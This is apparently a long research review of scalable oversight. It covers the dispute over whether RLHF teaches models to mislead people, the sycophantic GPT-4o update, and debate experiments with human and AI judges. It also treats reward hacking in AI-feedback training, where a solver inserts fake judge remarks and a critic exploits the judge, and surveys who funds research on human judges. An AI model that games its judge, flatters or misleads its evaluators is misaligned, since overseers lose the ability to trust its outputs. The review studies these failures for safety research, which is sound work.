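Wen and colleagues presented this as something that ordinary RLHF produces. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagree. During training, the model received only the beginning of each story, about 480 tokens (words or parts of words) out of roughly 5,000. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this wasn't enough to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. A model can hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

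Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with user preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. So the missing text explains why the model didn't improve, but the original decline also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

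The critics tested only one of the three rewards and didn't repeat the experiment with people. The problem was milder for programs, where about a third of the tasks were cut short and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

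The same post includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. They argue that cutting texts short is common in training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read it. The second point is partly convincing, because scalable oversight is meant for judges who can't check everything. But it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions also lacked the story, and the original paper never mentioned either choice.

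The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, at least for the stories. But it doesn't change what happened when people judged the trained models' answers. If training rewards approval and the system has no good way to find the right answer, people can become much worse judges of its answers without noticing. This may be rare in routine training, but it could easily happen on problems too hard for both the system and its judges.

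### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can teach a system to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

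One case shows that a leading developer can miss the problem and let it reach the public. It is also an everyday example of systematic error, since averaging people's ratings doesn't remove a slight preference for flattery that most of them share.

The case can't show how often this happens. People notice blatant flattery, but a system that misled them more subtly might go unnoticed. It is also hard to say how much of the change came from user feedback, because a product release has no comparison group.

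The case also provides little evidence about whether people can tell true answers from false ones. Users may approve of an answer because they enjoyed it, whereas the evaluators in the other studies were trying to be accurate and were often paid more when they were. Encouragingly, people recognised the flattery within days once they saw it across many conversations, even though approval of individual answers had rewarded it. Judges may be better at assessing a system's general behaviour than one answer at a time.

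### How far this contradicts the debate experiments

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that debate helps people comes from differences in the accuracy of the advice used for comparison. The single adviser in debate experiments is usually right only half the time, whereas Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with a model that was right 75% of the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's advantage would probably have disappeared against an adviser who was right about 70% of the time, so even a full debate probably wouldn't improve overall accuracy much in Recchia and colleagues' setting.

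In both sets of results, the method helped people when the system was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and debate protected people from persuasive wrong arguments better than a single adviser did. If one undetected error could be disastrous, a method that catches more errors may be worth using even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged.

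Confirmation bias is a more serious problem for debate. Judges in a typical debate experiment don't know which side the system favours. Outside the laboratory they may know or guess, and so begin the debate leaning towards that side. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful system is telling the truth about its own goals, and who already trusts it because it is so capable at everything else. Experimenters could test this by telling some judges the system's own answer before the debate begins.

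Wen and colleagues' results don't contradict the debate experiments either, because the debaters in those experiments hadn't trained on the human judges' verdicts. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had no opponent to point out an invented statistic or a test they had forgotten to run. Experimenters could check whether an opponent would be enough to keep people from approving wrong answers by training debaters on an equally flawed imitation of human judgement and measuring how often real people still approve them.

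## Whether AI judges make the question obsolete

Irving and Askell assumed that people would give the verdicts that train an AI system. A language model can give them instead, in a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If AI judges replace human ones, how well people judge may no longer matter much.

Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team argues for AI judges in a blog post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A single attempt at a task can be millions of tokens long, and training requires judging a huge number of attempts. A person would need around 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't judge whether code will be easy to maintain or whether a piece of writing is good. The team therefore expects each generation of AI systems to supply the rewards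 for training the next. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but they wouldn't judge the outputs directly.

There are good arguments for this. The judge can be weaker than the system being trained if debate makes up the difference, and a judge from the previous generation may not be much weaker. The debate safety case already leaves most verdicts to a model. An AI judge is also easier to study, since an experimenter can run a whole training process against it, then repeat it with different rules, which would be extremely expensive with human judges.

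### Google DeepMind's debate training

The team tested the idea on mathematics problems similar to those in American school competitions. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
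4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is the rest.

Training changed the model that played Alice and Bob but not the judge. The comparison runs had no Bob, and the judge saw only Alice's solution. In both kinds of run, the team used an answer key only to measure how often Alice was right and how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, not to train the model.

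Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

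In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the AI judge alone and 74.7% with debate. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This figure is very uncertain because it comes from three runs without debate, four with debate and one with the true answers. The published intervals imply that the real share could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%, and even those intervals are too narrow because the researchers counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

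The stability matters more than the two-point gain. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, and would probably go on training while it fell. Comparing peaks therefore makes the runs without debate look better than they would be in practice.

#### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments his critiques grew longer and longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team got its good results only after capping his visible critique at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. Even then he quibbled over the wording of problems, and sometimes used bold type and demanded that the judge reject the solution. In some runs the team instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and he ended up behaving the same way.

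The team can tolerate some of this, because developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. But a word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. The team thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

Two single-player alternatives did worse than the ordinary AI judge. One asked Alice to write in short numbered steps, which should have made her solutions easier to check. The other asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, much as human raters do in RLHF, and Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one.

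The team also used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic got better at this only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for that directly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent, so Irving and Askell's worry about judges who won't listen to good reasons applies to AI judges as well.

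### Other experiments with weak AI judges

Researchers had used weak models in place of human judges for some time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks than in hidden-text experiments. Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debaters and reported that the judge became more accurate. But their debaters argued for assigned answers about QuALITY stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a system's own answers better.

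Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal investigated when debate helps a weak judge. A strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised these scores by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the proposer, in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and had no effect in the other two.

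In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 61–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–53% when there was one. These judges relied on a critic that had no better information than they did. Similarly, people who were given a model's critiques of summaries found fewer flaws on their own.

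With only five pairings, this is at most a plausible hypothesis, and the three successful pairings also used the most capable models. Rebuttals added nothing in these tests, where nobody trained the debaters. They did help in training when Google DeepMind's team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob then kept the verdicts reliable for longer and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. So a debate format that looks unnecessary in a single test may still matter once the debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

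Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the proposed solutions in that study became more accurate even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Google DeepMind's team attributes the difference from its own results partly to the easier problems Wells and colleagues used, most of which the model could solve before training.

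Answers can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It wrongly rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still gets twice as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes towards right solutions. Training pushes towards wrong answers when the judge accepts some kind of wrong answer more often than the right one. The same is true of human judges.

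### Whether a weak model errs as people do

We can apply results from a weak AI judge to people only if the two make similar mistakes, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Carro and colleagues found that small open models became less accurate after the same debates that helped people. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the trick of putting fake judge's remarks in a solution worked very well on the AI judge, but a person would probably notice them. People have weaknesses of their own, such as a liking for flattery.

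*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures how far these mistakes overlap. It uses judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Many of the items resemble oversight tasks, such as deciding whether a plan is dangerous or a model is lying. Three people answered each item without help, and the researchers used their most common answer.

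These panels were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%, but they often erred on different items. The panels were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a test model scored 70% or more, because they wanted tasks where both people and models could contribute. Their figures therefore overstate how often people can correct a model in general. The figures are still good evidence that two judges with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different weaknesses.

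An experiment with AI judges can show that a debate protocol still works after debaters are trained against a fixed, imperfect judge. That is valuable, and no experiment with human judges has shown it. But it doesn't show which wrong answers would fool people, or how often.

The overlap between models is also a problem for using AI judges. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the system in training will approve many of them. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge and the system were both Gemini models, and the team acknowledges that they had similar architectures and training data. People's errors are less like a model's, which is a reason to keep some human checks even when people are no more accurate than the AI judge.

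### Who certifies the AI judge

In the runs without debate, a developer who saw only Alice's reward would have thought she was steadily improving. Some failures would be visible without an answer key. For example, Bob winning almost every debate would have looked suspicious. But on a task with no known answers, someone would need another way to establish that the AI judge was still reliable.

Google DeepMind's team suggests training smaller models with a smaller judge and using a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. This is a sensible way to do research, but it can't certify the most powerful judge, because there is no stronger one to check it against. And since models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

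Another option is to test the judge on problems with known answers and assume that its reliability carries over to other problems. Irving and Askell's question about transfer between domains then applies to a model instead of a person. The team calls this the most critical open question about its results and warns that an AI judge may find it much harder to distinguish plausible arguments from sound ones in subjective areas. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, but that check also requires known answers.

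Developers could also compare the AI judge's verdicts with those of careful people, but this would miss any error those people share with the AI judge. So with an AI judge, developers need fewer human verdicts, but where there is no answer key, they may still depend on a few human verdicts being very good.

### Judgements about safety research

Those few verdicts would matter most in the setting that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where AI agents do the safety research. That research produces an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is pursuing a hidden goal, and developers deploy the system if the estimate looks low enough.

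Much of this work consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy for people to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but others are not. For example, a researcher may deliberately build a small model that deceives people and find a way to detect its lies. Someone must then decide how much this implies about a far more capable system that nobody built to deceive. The agents may also produce ten papers that point to the same reassuring conclusion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they could be wrong together, and treating them as independent would lead to far too much confidence in that conclusion.

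Researchers have always made mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on such corrections, because an overconfident estimate could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

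They also expect the agents' mistakes to be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents could also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Debate and similar methods would break such questions into smaller ones, but some of those would still be fuzzy. A judge might have to decide how relevant one experiment is, and experts might disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current protocols assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Breaking up the problem still helps if the small questions are easier to judge than the original. They consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

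Bowkis and colleagues would partly agree that AI judges should handle these questions too. They think agents must learn to do such tasks reliably, and that human approval is a poor signal for teaching them. But people would still have to decide whether to believe the final estimate, and the weaknesses that make them poor teachers would also make them poor at that decision.

### Rules, audits and research findings

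The case for using AI judges to supply rewards on very long tasks is convincing, and the accuracy of ordinary raters will probably matter less there than Irving and Askell expected. But the question remains, because the plan still depends on people to choose good rules, notice when an AI judge is failing and recognise bad research. These skills differ from picking the right answer after a debate. Voudouris and colleagues count limited attention and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision, and both would affect this work.

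Nobody appears to have tested systematically whether people can predict which rules will keep working during training. Google DeepMind's experiments provide some informal evidence, which is mixed. The researchers had good reasons to expect that numbered steps and comparisons between two solutions would make the judge harder to fool, but both ideas failed, while the word limit worked. The researchers could tell which ideas had failed because they had an answer key. Without one, they might have kept a bad rule that sounded reasonable.

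Audits are closer to what Shi and colleagues measured, because their raters assessed items on which a model had also given a verdict. The unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time when Sonnet was wrong, and the published figures imply that they were right about 76% of the time when it was right. If a panel like this audited 400 verdicts from an AI judge that is wrong 5% of the time, it would correct about 7 of the 20 errors and wrongly dispute about 90 of the 380 correct verdicts. Such an audit would be of little use unless someone could tell which objections were sound.

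These rates come from paid online raters and from items that were unusually hard for models, so professional auditors might do much better. People also seemed to have more to contribute on items about deceptive AI behaviour, where the panel was right and the model wrong relatively often. This is encouraging because detecting deception is one of the main purposes of an audit.

AI assistance made the panels less useful as a check. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

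| | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Task divided by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters with help did better when the model was right but corrected far fewer of its errors, which are what an audit is meant to find. With the divided tasks, raters often had little left to do. For example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts on questions about different cultures.

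Shi and colleagues ran each version as a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the decline. The helpers also lacked web search on two datasets where the models in the comparison had it. The decline is large, though, and fits the earlier finding that people rely too much on an assistant that shows its verdict.

Developers might do better by using unaided human verdicts only where the model is likely to be wrong, as Jain and colleagues did for fact-checking. Always choosing correctly between the panel and Sonnet would have given 78.0% accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to get this benefit reliably. The methods that Shi and colleagues tried came nowhere near it. Across 260 combinations of settings, choosing between human and model answers was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two.

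Moving people from judging to auditing could also make them worse at auditing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and argues that people who supervise an automated system gradually lose the skills they need when it fails. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Someone who no longer judges individual answers may likewise lose practice at spotting bad ones. The paper recommends rotating supervisors and giving them work that maintains their skills. Its evidence comes mainly from people using AI tools or other automation, so it isn't clear how quickly auditors of AI judges would lose their skills.

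How well people judge research findings has been studied least of all. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure it. In one, non-experts would work with AI agents on research problems that experts have already solved, but whose solutions appeared too recently for the agents to have learned them. In another, one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. Both designs provide known answers to check people's judgments against, which real safety research lacks. There appear to be no published results from either, so nobody seems to have measured how well people do the task on which the safety of an AI-run research programme would most depend.

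## Who studies human judges now, and who pays for it

Voudouris and colleagues claim that human judgements are under-examined. Published experiments, author affiliations and grant announcements allow a partial check, because they give a fair idea of who has studied human judges since 2019 and who paid for some of that work.

### What became of the 2019 effort

OpenAI advertised for social scientists in February 2019, and Barnes and Christiano ran their physics debates there later that year. Their 2020 write-up appears to be the last report OpenAI published on a debate experiment with human judges. The company's later studies of human evaluators, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, were about critiques of a single answer.

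Irving moved to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist by July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Since then he has worked on the theory of debate and co-written *AI alignment is a human problem*, which argues for more research on people. Askell also left OpenAI. Her website still has a summary of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

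The New York University team ran the 2023 experiment that first showed a clear benefit from debate. Julian Michael, one of its leaders, reviewed the evidence in his 2024 talk, but the team doesn't appear to have published another debate experiment with human judges.

### Who has run experiments since 2025

In 2025 and 2026, at least six teams published experiments in which people judged AI outputs or debates. The five teams in the table recruited about 1,760 people in total.

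| Team | What people judged | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | debates and consultancies about COVID-19 | 68 |
| Google DeepMind (Jain and colleagues, 2025) | sentences from Gemini's answers | 475 |
| Modulo Research (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) | a model's answers on law, surgery and Lojban | 298 |
| University of Buenos Aires (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | debates and consultancies about science | 507 |
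| Sampura Research (Shi and colleagues, 2026) | items resembling oversight tasks | 416 |

These numbers are respectable, but none of these five teams trained debaters, or any other AI system, to persuade the people in its experiment.

#### Google DeepMind and Sampura

Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team published a fact-checking study with human judges in October 2025, but its 2026 experiments on debate training used an AI judge. The company may well collect human verdicts that it doesn't publish.

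Rishub Jain, who led the fact-checking study, has left Google DeepMind. Sampura Research's *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* announces that its founders left the company to start a nonprofit that combines human and AI judgements for oversight. The work began on a very small budget of $18,000 in autumn 2025, according to Jain's funding request for the project, *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*. Jain put in $2,000 of his own money, and the rest came from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. About 90% went on experiments with people. SPAR gave another $20,000 for spring 2026, and Jain budgeted $30,000 more, half of it for human experiments. He had 25 advisers and mentees.

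Sampura has since raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. This appears to be by far the largest sum that any organisation has raised mainly for work on human judgement in AI oversight. The founders also want to build a system in which people and AI judge together, so only part of the money will go on measuring people. The experiments so far were short of money. Shi and colleagues tested one form of AI help with Anthropic's Sonnet and the other with Google's Gemini because, they say, they couldn't afford to test both forms with both models. As a result, they can't tell whether a difference came from the form of help or from the model.

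The team spent part of the money building its own platform for collecting ratings, because ordinary survey software wasn't detailed enough. Jain plans to let other researchers use it for free. The team also reviewed more than forty existing collections of test questions and kept eight. Common problems with the others were that models already scored too well on them or that an unvalidated language model had produced the answer key. Without this work to build on, a new group would have to repeat much of it before testing any judges.

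One commenter on Sampura's announcement doubted that the work would help safety in particular. The founders want their methods to work on ordinary capability tasks as well as safety tasks, and better oversight of ordinary tasks also helps companies build more capable systems. If the commenter is right, companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of this research. They have less reason to pay for tests on problems that don't affect a product, such as whether people can recognise bad safety research.

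#### Modulo Research

Modulo is much smaller. *Confirmation bias* has seven authors, and only Gabriel Recchia lists Modulo as his affiliation. The other six list five other organisations, including Princeton University and a laboratory at Kathmandu University.

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, recommended a grant of $408,255 over two years for Recchia's research. The grant also covers building datasets and evaluating what models can do, so only part of it pays for the study of human judges. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds, estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. One year of Recchia's grant would be 1.7% of that.

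#### The University of Buenos Aires group

Carro and colleagues are 17 researchers with affiliations in Argentina, Italy, Spain and France. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted their paper for 2026. They also wrote the 2025 paper on debaters' beliefs, so this is a continuing line of work.

Their paper's title and main finding are about people, but its experiments produced 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 AI ones, about 150 times as many. Because AI judges are cheaper, the researchers could compare them across eight models, several ways of instilling a belief and two panel sizes. They tested people in five conditions.

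#### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has probably done more than any other organisation to define the problem. Its researchers have produced theory, research agendas and arguments for the field. They include Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on the alignment team, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who is the institute's research director for societal impacts and co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem*.

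They have published fewer experiments on how accurately people judge. Sampura's study, which has Voudouris among its four senior authors, appears to be the closest the alignment team has come to a large experiment of this kind. In practice, the institute therefore contributes mainly as a funder.

#### Work outside the main groups

Several people study the judges' biases directly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates whose arguments exploited known biases. It also classifies the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were right more often, though the groups were small and some of the stories were harder than others. But no type of reasoning protected judges from the biases, which suggests that training them to concentrate on the evidence may not be enough.

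*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a project with a similar aim, which planned to release its first dataset and model of human judges by September 2026. The researchers move an advantage, such as a persuasive type of argument, from one side of the debate to the other. If the winner changes, the advantage may have decided the debate.

This design can reveal errors even without an answer key. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the true one stays the same when the advantage moves. Whenever the two verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong. If they differ in 30% of pairs, at least 15% of all verdicts are wrong, whichever answer is true. The real error rate could be much higher, since this method misses the errors of judges who are wrong both times. A lower limit would still be useful on questions where nobody knows the answer, which is where an estimate matters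 most to Irving's proposal for avoiding systematic errors.

Some theorists have also begun to produce results that take such estimates as inputs. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person checks a model's answer over several rounds, and the guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim even when the person does it properly, and on how often the person does it wrongly. Anyone applying the result has to supply both rates for their own case, and only experiments with people can provide the second.

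### What the Alignment Project asks researchers to do

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers include governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI published a list of research problems for applicants, and its cognitive science section takes many of its questions from Irving and Askell.

UK AISI asks applicants to design a procedure that leads to good outputs from a model despite systematic errors by the people rating it. In the hypothetical case, the model knows more than its raters, and developers use their ratings to train it. The quality of its outputs is knowable in principle, even if the raters can't see it. Weaker AI systems may help the raters.

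The institute suggests eight questions about this situation. Researchers had already studied some of them, and others have since received at least a first test:

- Does it help to give confident raters more weight, to pool several raters' verdicts, or to let raters talk first? Carro and colleagues tried all three after debates, and only the discussion had no measurable benefit.
- Does more time help? It made almost no difference in Parrish and colleagues' pilot.
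- Does it help to question the model, and which questions work best? Participants in the experiments by Bowman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues could do this, but neither team set out to find the best questions.
- Do raters ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it too closely? Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found that people often follow it too closely.
- Can people tell which of two copies of a model is right when one criticises the other? This is the question that debate experiments address.
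- Are there surface signs that an AI expert is trustworthy, as a human expert's tone or confidence sometimes is? There appears to be no experiment on this with human judges of AI debates.

None of these experiments fully answers UK AISI's questions. UK AISI wants to know whether changing how people rate leads to a better-trained model, and most of the experiments measure only the raters' verdicts.

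A second set of problems involves running oversight protocols with people. UK AISI wants tests of prover-estimator debate, of stability, and of whether cross-examination helps human judges, as Barnes and Christiano thought. There still appear to be no published results with human participants on any of the three.

The third set is about auditing AI agents that might be working against their developers. The institute wants trials of cheap and effective ways for people to check suspicious actions. Auditors will often be reading unfamiliar code, and some of it may involve confidential information they aren't allowed to see, so someone would have to find a way to redact that information without removing the evidence.

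### What the Alignment Project has funded

The UK AI Security Institute announced the first awards in February 2026, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, or about one application in thirteen. The programme's total funding was by then £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which had advertised in 2019 for social scientists to work on many of the same questions.

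The programme funds cognitive science alongside mathematics, learning theory, economics and other fields, so not all of the £27 million pays for research on human judges. Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, more than Modulo received from Open Philanthropy.

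Descriptions of six projects give some idea of what the money supports. The UK AI Security Institute picked out three to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying incentives for AI systems.
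- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. One is a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system. The other, led by John Duchi, is a study of what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The sixth is at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, where researchers will study whether models can detect that they are being tested. That grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, but none of the six descriptions gives the amount awarded.

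Duchi's project is the closest to the subject, and even its description is about preferences rather than how accurately people judge. But six projects are too few to say much about the other 54. If 15 of the 60 measured human judges, a random sample of six would miss all 15 about 16% of the time, and these six weren't chosen at random.

The programme has some expertise in psychology. The seven advisers named by the UK AI Security Institute include Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University, and Sydney Levine, who studies moral judgement. The others mostly come from computer science.

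The funding is less certain to continue. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August it said on its programme page that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. No new round appears to have opened since. AISI's *Grants* page also describes a Challenge Fund offering £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund concentrates on four security problems but accepts proposals on other topics, so a study of human judges might qualify.

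### The position paper and the workshop

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues argue that human judgement matters at every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. They want a research programme on five weaknesses in human supervision:

- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People disagree about values.
- People have limited attention and can check only so much.
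- People are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- People can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Irving and Askell's question falls mostly under the first and last of these. Disagreement about values is a different problem, because there may be no correct answer to score a judge against. Research on the whole programme could therefore grow a lot without producing many more measurements of how accurate judges are.

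In their proposal for a half-day workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Voudouris and colleagues describe the workshop as "a call to arms" and say that cognitive scientists have had little influence on how companies develop leading AI systems. Two of the four questions they list concern judges: how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, and what human feedback really measures. They mark five of the six planned talks as addressing what AI systems should be aligned to, three as addressing supervision of stronger agents, and two as addressing the meaning of feedback. None of the talk titles mentions an experiment on how accurately people judge AI.

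Those who organised the workshop or wrote the position paper have an interest in persuading others that the field is too small. Voudouris and Summerfield are involved in both, and work for the institute that runs the Alignment Project. The workshop's closing session was to include information about its funding. The same few people also appear repeatedly in the research. Voudouris is an author of the position paper, the workshop proposal, the paper on judge hacking and juries, and Sampura's study. This overlap partly reflects how few specialists there are, but it also means that several papers calling for more work on human judges do not amount to as many independent opinions.

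### A count of debate experiments

Counting papers is a more independent check. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate research in October 2026 to introduce their own experiment, not to show that anything was neglected. The table includes every debate experiment since 2022 that they discuss, plus their own, sorted by whether any person acted as a judge. It leaves out theoretical papers, and also one study with multiple AI agents because Carro and colleagues don't mention who judged it.

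| Year | People judged | Only AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues (two papers) | |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues; Arnesen and colleagues |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*; Wells and colleagues; *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* |
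| Total | 6 | 6 |

Although the total is even, the share of experiments with human judges has fallen over time. People judged all three of the experiments from 2022 and 2023, but only three of the nine since then, and those three also used AI judges. The number of experiments with human judges has stayed at one or two a year while the number with AI judges has grown. All three papers that trained debaters used only AI judges.

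In a count of twelve papers, one or two omissions would change the picture slightly. The review omits *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which had human judges and appeared in the same month, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which compares debate with a procedure based on mediation, in which the experts work together to resolve their disagreement. The count also gives a study with 19 judges the same weight as one with 507, and it can't include anything that companies keep to themselves.

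Research on human judges seems more active outside debate. In at least seven papers since 2022, people rated AI answers with or without AI help: those by Saunders, Bowman, McAleese, Wen, Jain, Recchia, Shi and their colleagues. These seven came from a search for studies with people, so their number can't be fairly compared with the number of AI-only papers. Of the seven, only Wen and colleagues measured how much worse people's verdicts became after a model had trained on an imitation of their judgement.

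## Whether more funding and hiring would pay off

A few large experiments on human judges look worth funding, because they could change how developers train and check AI systems and would cost little by the field's standards. The case for expanding research on human judges more generally is weaker. The value of any new study depends on whether anyone would act on the results and whether it would produce a clear answer or another suggestive one.

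### What new experiments could change

Research funded now might show early that human judges fail. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that finding this out early would leave more time to switch to other methods, or for policymakers to slow down dangerous development. For example, after the physics debates at OpenAI exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, theorists began looking for rules that avoid it and developed prover-estimator debate.

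Disappointing results don't always have such a clear effect. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes a 2024 Google DeepMind paper in which people and AI together were modestly better at finding vulnerabilities than AI alone. The small advantage discouraged some of the team, but Rishub Jain, who later co-founded Sampura Research, thought they had only begun to explore the approach. A result is much more likely to change what people work on if the funder has decided beforehand how large an effect would matter.

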